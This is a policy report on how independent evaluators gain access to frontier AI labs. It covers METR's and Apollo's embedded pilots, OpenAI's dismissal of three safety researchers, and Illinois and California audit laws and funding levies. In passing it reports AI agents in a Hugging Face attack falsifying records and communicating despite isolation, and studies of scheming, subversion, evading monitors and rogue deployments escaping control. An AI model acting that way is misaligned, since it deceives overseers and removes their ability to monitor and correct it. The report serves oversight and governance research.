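Money would help most with the shortage of staff. A larger METR could measure more public models, investigate an incident without taking people off other projects, and finish its checks faster. An evaluator with a few million dollars to spare could also buy zero-days for a realistic hacking test, though it might reasonably refuse to deal in that market.

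With enough money, the measurement problem would shrink but wouldn't go away. Evaluators could pay for hundreds of long human attempts at once and start building tests well before models were capable enough to require them. They would still have to wait for people to finish the tasks and lack good ways to score judgement. Part of the difficulty is scientific, and more researchers would make a solution more likely but not certain.

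More donations would not free evaluators from needing the laboratories' consent. A richer evaluator would have no greater right to see a model in training, examine how a company uses it internally, or hold the company to a policy it has decided to rewrite. Extra staff would be of little use if a laboratory offered three days with a new model over one shared connection. With more money, an evaluator might be confident enough to refuse such terms, but the laboratory could then release the model without the evaluation.

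## Does working inside the laboratories give evaluators the lead?

Evaluators can't insist on access, but laboratories can offer more of it. In 2026 several did, beginning with a one-month exercise in which four companies shared internal models and records with METR. By the autumn, evaluators had desks and company laptops at Anthropic. This brings them closer to decisions they used to learn about late, but it is less clear that it lets them decide what to investigate.

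### A pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

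METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had less independence a month later, when OpenAI could block conclusions in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

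The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR promised to tell readers only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any such note. A company could also leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and left.

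METR admits that its need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced both this design and smaller decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to the public, because a legislator or customer would like to know which company has the worst safeguards.

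METR judged small rogue deployments plausible and expected them to become much harder to shut down within months. It tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The pilot is also an example of an evaluator choosing the question. METR assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to escape control, and four competing laboratories agreed to supply the evidence.

### Two ways of letting evaluators in

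Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and employee-level access.

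SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's access afterwards. Anthropic's work with Faculty, the Accenture business that it pays, is also at an early stage.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and counts the work towards its commitments under the White House accord on AI. It calls the four organisations "embedded assessors", but each has a separate task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger Zvi quote the company's terms at length. A dash in the table marks a missing detail.

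| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six people | Apollo: six people. Others: – |
| Duration | – | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027. Others: – |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Depends on the task: selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records, plus some staff |
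| Who sets the questions | METR, on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope. METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports and Goodfire some of what it learns. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. METR: – |
| Redactions | Narrow categories only, and METR can challenge them in public | Apollo: OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Others: – |

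Apollo's task is to check four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will report on training before it moves on to the other three claims.

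METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover the right things. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

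The two companies differ most over conversations with staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If an unapproved OpenAI employee contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

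Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer told Apollo that staff had ignored a warning from a monitoring system, Apollo would need to find a record of the warning or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. This rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing mistaken rumours about OpenAI, but it makes informants less useful when there are few records, which is when they matter most.

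### What deep access has produced

The best-documented example of confidential access producing criticism is METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR found the report's case on automated research inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which someone with only the public summary would have had little chance of noticing.

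METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A test for full automation would miss this speedup.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models was very low. It relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

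Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR assessed them in a separate updated review, and advised readers to prefer the original because it covered what Anthropic had first submitted. Keeping both reviews left the criticism on record. However, most of the evidence remained private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic's case depended on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, and that METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the report.

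Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier that detects dangerous requests. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top scores on its best tests. The blog describes that rating as unchanged, although METR had described Anthropic's February claim as one of "very low" risk.

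METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's report on 20 October, nearly ten weeks after the report came out, and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after. During that time, Anthropic finished training more models. Deep access has therefore not yet removed the delay that affects other evaluations, although METR's 11-week investigation at the company did cover some of the newer models.

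It is also hard to say how much METR's criticism in May influenced what Anthropic did next. METR had asked for better evidence and warned about acceleration short of full automation, and by August it was inside the company measuring such acceleration. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. Both accounts could be true, and Anthropic's safety policy already had a threshold for this kind of acceleration.

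The investigation also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months before, according to The Indian Express. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves the same caution METR recommended in May, citing its own research on how badly people estimate such effects.

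McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and said that METR had reached them with complete independence. In response, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy, along with new steps on safety and security. He also defended the redactions that had removed much of METR's reasoning, but acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check.

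McCandlish argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about. The argument has some merit, because an exact description of which uses of AI speed up research would be valuable to any competitor. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead as it prepares to sell shares to the public, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. McCandlish himself called the decision a trade-off, and Anthropic made it alone, with a lot of money at stake.

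At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents during the summer, but they agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, as Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who works inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

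Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, verbally and without details, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

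Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, but didn't say how. The company said it agreed with the letter on keeping models monitorable and remained committed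 to outside assessors.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the most detailed account. OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that researcher on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. They say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

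The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages would prevent a company from checking what its staff had shared, and OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing. But many people use them for ordinary privacy, so their use doesn't prove a leak. An employee could also break a rule in good faith while doing useful safety work, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against a critic. OpenAI could make its case more convincing by saying what kind of information was involved, without revealing the information itself.

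Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking openly to evaluators. An engineer who doesn't know what OpenAI allows employees to share has good reason to say as little as possible. One of the researchers' fears did not come true, because OpenAI included METR in the November pilots.

The dispute also concerns a subject that METR can't study freely at Anthropic. The dismissed researchers had warned OpenAI about new architectures (the basic designs of models) that could be more capable but harder to understand or control. Evaluators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, and a design that did more of its thinking in numbers instead of words would remove much of that evidence. Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits to METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. METR could still notice that a model's reasoning had become less readable,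 but it might not learn which design decision was responsible, or learn it in time to object.

### Do the pilots keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Many safety researchers say the November pilots don't provide that access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees' conversations can alert evaluators to problems they hadn't thought to ask about.

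Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which staff the team can interview. For Apollo, OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's main points come from the published terms. Zvi adds that no pilot covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

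Balesni's account suggests that OpenAI had begun to narrow the access before the announcement. He wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope, and that he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate, given Altman's promise.

OpenAI's stated reason is that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and help develop such standards. It says its procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors would get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for judging safety claims.

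Starting small is sensible when nobody has much experience. OpenAI is also admitting four organisations at once, which creates more opportunities for a leak than admitting one. Some have commercial interests: Apollo sells a tool for monitoring agents, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire is said to have turned down.

But these reasons don't explain METR's terms at OpenAI. METR has much broader access at Anthropic, under the same lack of standards. In October METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope it had agreed to was "less expansive". Since the evaluator is the same, the difference must come mostly from what each company was willing to allow. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring more broadly, but they haven't settled the scope.

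On the present terms, the critics are right that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. The pilots are still better than a few days with a nearly finished model. If all six members of Apollo's team work full-time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days in total on the assessment. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent at most 18 working days in total on OpenAI's premises.

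### How far an embedded evaluator resembles a bank examiner

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Their working conditions are similar, since both groups are on site for long periods, can look at internal records without negotiating access each time, and learn how the organisation really works.

The comparison with bank examiners fits much less well on power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that has a legal right to see the bank's records and can order it to change its practices. The bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, and it can't require Anthropic to change anything or to renew the arrangement.

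Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticises the comparison with bank examiners in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* because of the difference in numbers. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Krell expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and to leave important things unread. His conclusion that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" is too strong if they choose a few questions carefully, but it is a fair warning against treating their work as a check of the whole company. AI could help with the reading, but Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt found its analyses in the Hugging Face investigation too often wrong or overconfident.

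METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in the United States, whose findings about a particular bank are normally confidential. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic and say publicly when it thinks a redaction is unjustified. METR can't issue orders, so speaking publicly is its main source of influence, and this works only as long as the company cares about its reputation.

### Who chooses the questions

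Embedding evaluators in the laboratories has so far increased their access much more than their influence over the research agenda. It has given them some control over which questions they ask about a particular company, most clearly at Anthropic.

Evaluators have helped to write the questions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers let outsiders study three subjects: misalignment, whether agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating research. The work on misalignment would include whether training hides evidence of something worse. Apollo Research argued for outside assessments of whole training runs because it thought that testing the final model wouldn't be enough to detect scheming. According to its *About Apollo*, Apollo published a post on 8 November on four claims that every developer's safety case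 must make about scheming. Eight days later, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo assess four claims about scheming.

OpenAI decided how much of each proposal to accept. It let METR choose its own searches and experiments, but only within one training run. Even at Anthropic, where METR has the most freedom, the company chose the evaluator and excluded model architecture. Nobody else with authority over Anthropic had ordered a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external one of the risk report, but hadn't done so for the August edition (Zvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

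Goodfire may have the most direct influence on how OpenAI trains its models, because its findings go to the people doing the training, who can act on them at once. Its work also looks more like ordinary consulting than the other assessors' work does. An evaluator that helps to fix a model can change the laboratory's research from inside, but will find it harder to judge the result impartially.

Embedded work also takes up staff who could pursue their own questions. If METR placed six of its roughly 25 technical staff in each of the four companies that took part in the *Frontier Risk Report*, almost nobody would be left to develop new methods. METR can hire more people with the money it has raised, but they would face the same choice between studying a company's current models and working on problems that no company has asked about.

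Evaluators' findings from inside the laboratories also have to reach other researchers before they can influence the field. METR's best evidence on why Anthropic is speeding up remains secret, and Transluce won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A university group can't repeat or improve an experiment without reading the evidence, so these findings may affect one company's next model without changing what anyone else studies.

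## Can audit laws and independent funding end the dependence?

Embedded evaluators still work in a laboratory by invitation. A law could give outsiders a right to inspect, and a fund outside the laboratories' control could pay them. Illinois has passed such a law, but the fund is still a proposal.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

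The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a company like Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, could audit Anthropic. A laboratory that dismisses a strict auditor will still have to find another.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the company has published. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The act names no arbitrator for disputes about what is necessary, and only the state's Attorney General can take the company to court.

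The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so they may know less about the company than the auditor it hired.

The auditor largely checks whether the company keeps its own promises, because the act requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the risks of using models internally, but the company sets the thresholds. The company can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its pledge to pause if this law had applied, and the next auditor would have used the weaker policy.

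A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A public finding that it had broken its own policy would probably worry the company more than the fine.

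### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a laboratory to show anyone anything. The first concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the approval criteria by 1 January 2028. Developers can choose whether to hire an IVO, which may charge them market rates. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, which gives companies some reason to commission one.

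The second law regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers must first join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who breaks the rules can lose that registration. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended the ban until 12 months after the audit, which is closer to the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

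MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws and the Illinois one. None of the three lets anyone but the developer choose the auditor, though the companies' support doesn't prove that the laws are weak.

In the European Union, the Code of Practice under the AI Act also requires developers to have an independent assessment in certain situations, as Tech Policy Press notes. Developers can sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the act.

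### Which incidents a laboratory must report

Incident reports could tell outsiders about a problem while it is still fresh. California's earlier frontier law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), provided much of the model for Illinois, which closely tracks its definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the Illinois version, a "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

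- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

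Developers must report an incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition is narrow. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the rule on deception could plausibly have applied. Some agents did falsify records, and they communicated although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. But the state would have had to show that this amounted to deceiving OpenAI and that it demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. Near misses like this one are more common than disasters, and researchers could learn a lot from them.

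Another provision of the Illinois act covers internal models better. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could learn about a model's risks from these summaries long before the model is released. But the summaries are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outside researchers won't be able to use them.

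### The federal bill and the White House accord

Congress is considering a stricter audit rule. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed by the Department of Commerce, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

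The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on audits, transparency and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave more protective state laws in force. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress passes a federal audit rule at least as strict as Illinois's, the state can let developers comply with the federal rule instead.

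Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers.

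Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. No evaluator or audit law provides a comparable power. But the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

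The White House has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but nobody can enforce it in court. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as self-regulation that could devalue independent verification.

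The accord did start sooner than the laws will. OpenAI counts its four pilots with outside assessors towards the accord, and they began more than a year before the Illinois audits are due. But OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators before it signed, so the accord may have changed little.

| Rule | What a laboratory must show | Start | Penalty for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whatever its auditor reasonably needs, once a year | 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
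| California SB 813 | Nothing, unless it chooses to hire an IVO | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing (the law regulates auditors) | 1 January 2029 | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Evidence for an IVO, every six months | Not yet law | – |
| White House accord | Evidence for an external auditor, voluntarily | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

### How an independent verification organisation would work

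Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that licenses IVOs should never evaluate AI itself. A non-profit could do the job, as ABET does in accrediting American engineering degrees. By their standard, an early draft of the federal legislation was seriously flawed because it would have made CAISI the main licensing body. CAISI tests models, so it would have been judging organisations that do the same work.

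Licences would cover particular kinds of work. An IVO with a licence to assess AI tutors couldn't automatically assess hacking skills. The licensing body would also review the quality of each IVO's work. If a company disputed a finding, a panel of one or more IVOs with no part in the original evaluation would examine it. A separate arbitrator would decide disputes about access, under this procedure:

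1. Before testing, the IVO writes a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs.
2. The licensing body checks that the requests are proportionate to the question and the risk.
3. If the company objects, it has to propose an alternative.
4. If they still disagree, the arbitrator makes a binding decision.
5. The IVO reports what it couldn't assess. "Insufficient evidence" counts as a valid result, so a company can't pass by withholding information.

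During the investigation at OpenAI, the investigators could press for more transcripts only by warning that their report would be incomplete. Under this procedure, they could have demanded the transcripts, and an arbitrator could have decided whether OpenAI's safeguards were within the investigation's scope.

Current laws concentrate on catastrophic risks at a few developers, but Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to also help the businesses, schools and public agencies that use AI. Under their proposal, whether a system needs an evaluation would depend on its use. The same model might need one for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

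This would give evaluators badly needed customers other than the laboratories, but it could also spread a small workforce over thousands of ordinary products. Two of the paper's four authors organise a project that develops tests of AI in real-world use, so they have an interest in this wider market. The problem the paper describes is still real, because a business that buys an AI tool rarely has the information it needs to test it properly.

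The main practical difficulty is that the paper's system needs a licensing body, an arbitrator, a fund, a certification scheme for evaluators and institutions that check their methods before it can work. Most of these don't exist yet or have no mandate to work with IVOs.

### Who should pay

When a client chooses and pays its own examiner, it can look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors trusted ratings that understated the risk. The Illinois law bans payment for a particular result, but it doesn't stop a developer from switching auditors the following year.

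Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund. An administrator would choose the IVO and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, regardless of its findings. A company could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Example or precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
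| Fee from the client | The laboratory | Illinois audits, credit ratings | Evaluators compete to please the client |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Meta's Oversight Board | Companies can stop contributing |
| Compulsory levy | A public or independent body | The American accounting oversight board | Needs a law, which companies may try to weaken |
| Public grant | A government | UK AISI's funding for METR | Depends on politics and annual budgets |

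Tech Policy Press proposes an industry fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators who worked with only one company would have to stop working with it after a set period. Companies could set this up without waiting for legislation.

They could also let the fund run out. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, but the board still relies on the company for further contributions.

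A levy would avoid this problem. Suppose a public body charged each laboratory 0.1% of its annual revenue. If Anthropic earned $65 billion over a full year, the levy would be:

$65 billion × 0.001 = $65 million

That is about eight times what METR spent in 2024, and would pay for 65 AAL-2 audits if each cost $1 million, the minimum that Brundage and colleagues give. The company's revenue figure comes from one unnamed source and assumes that it keeps earning at the same rate, so the example only shows the scale. A developer just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a single AAL-1 audit.

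Anthropic already expects to spend about three times this levy each year on its arrangement with Accenture, so who controlled the levy's money would matter more than how much it raised.

A levy on revenue also has a drawback, because the fund would grow with the laboratories' revenue. Legislators could instead set a budget and divide the cost among the companies. Illinois will do this to cover the cost of administering its law, but that money won't pay the auditors.

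A public grant involves no payment from the laboratories, but taxpayers would then pay for checking some of the world's richest companies. The best arrangement is probably a levy run by an independent administrator, supplemented by public money for work that no company's audit requires.

### Who checks the auditors, and who protects the testers

After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects the work of company auditors. Companies have to fund it, and a government regulator approves its budget. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards.

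Kalkar and colleagues describe inspections in which the overseer would re-examine a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that had attracted credible complaints. If an IVO's conclusions lacked support, it would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and it could lose its licence for serious failures. Leniency would then be riskier, because an auditor that favoured one client could lose the right to audit at all.

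But without detailed rules like those in accounting, an overseer would find it much harder to judge whether an evaluator's elicitation was good enough than to check whether the evaluator had disclosed a conflict of interest or followed its plan. The overseer would also have to hire from the same few hundred specialists who do the evaluations.

Researchers who test a model without an invitation need protection from the company that made it. Trying to break the model's safeguards may violate the company's terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith research and auditing that follows established good practice.

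An early federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This seems too generous to auditors, because people harmed by a dangerous model couldn't sue an IVO that had carelessly approved it. The draft also offered no protection to unlicensed university groups. A narrower safe harbour could protect researchers who test a company's model while leaving them liable if they attack somebody else's computers.

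The Illinois law would do little to protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. It protects staff who work on serious safety risks, but only when they report a danger or a violation to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. An employee in the position of the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI would have to rely on other laws when speaking to METR.

### Could audits become checklists?

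Kalkar et al. and Brundage et al. both support audits but warn that these could become a routine exercise. An auditor who has to answer the same questions every year will want a standard procedure, and companies will learn what it covers and prepare for it. An auditor is also less likely to end up in a dispute by reporting that a document exists than by arguing that the experiment behind it was badly designed.

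BSA, a software trade group, told MLex that California was creating an auditing regime before the standards for it existed. Business groups have an interest in delay, but the objection is partly right. If a law required auditors to certify that a model wasn't sandbagging, they would have to certify something nobody can yet test reliably.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with requirements that auditors can already verify and adding others as methods improve. Auditors would have to say when no reliable method exists for a question. This is a good answer to BSA, as long as somebody pays for better methods in the meantime.

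A yearly checklist is even less useful because new models come out so often. Leading laboratories release one about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so an annual audit might cover six models that customers were already using. Brundage and colleagues propose combining thorough reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. They would also withdraw an audit's conclusions once its assumptions no longer held.

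Audits would put a noticeable but probably manageable demand on staff. Suppose a law required ten developers to be audited once a year, and each audit took six people four months, as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI did. The audits would need the equivalent of 20 full-time staff, or 40 if each developer were audited twice a year. That is a substantial share of a specialist workforce that numbered only a few hundred at the start of 2026, and the most experienced people would be in greatest demand.

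Accounting firms could take over some of this work, and California has made that easier by exempting licensed accountants from parts of AB 1405 under certain conditions. Accountants are well suited to checking internal controls and records of decisions, which would free specialists for technical questions. The drawback is that accountants are used to working from checklists. A sensible law would use both groups and require the specialists to examine the experiments directly.

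### Does a right to inspect give capacity for research?

A right to inspect gives an auditor evidence about one company, but not the means to do research. Under the Illinois act, the auditor's job is to determine whether the developer has complied. The act doesn't mention compute or permission to train or modify a model. The developer can stop the auditor from keeping copies, so an auditor who notices something scientifically interesting may be unable to study it further or show it to anyone else.

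Inspection could still help research indirectly. Auditors might find that several companies rely on the same weak test, and other researchers could then work on a better one. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues propose that IVOs share anonymous findings about common failures with standards bodies and policymakers. Illinois will publish only the redacted audit reports and an annual summary of incidents.

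Money from a levy could do more. One part of the fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would pay for training, reusable methods and other work that any evaluator could use, and another for repeating experiments and responding to incidents. If a fifth of the $65 million in the example went to new methods, researchers would have $13 million a year, more than METR spent in all of 2024.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, shows that joint funding from government and industry can support independent research. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it, while one committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the funders. But its researchers can measure polluted air without a carmaker's permission, whereas studying an unreleased AI model requires access from the laboratory that built it.

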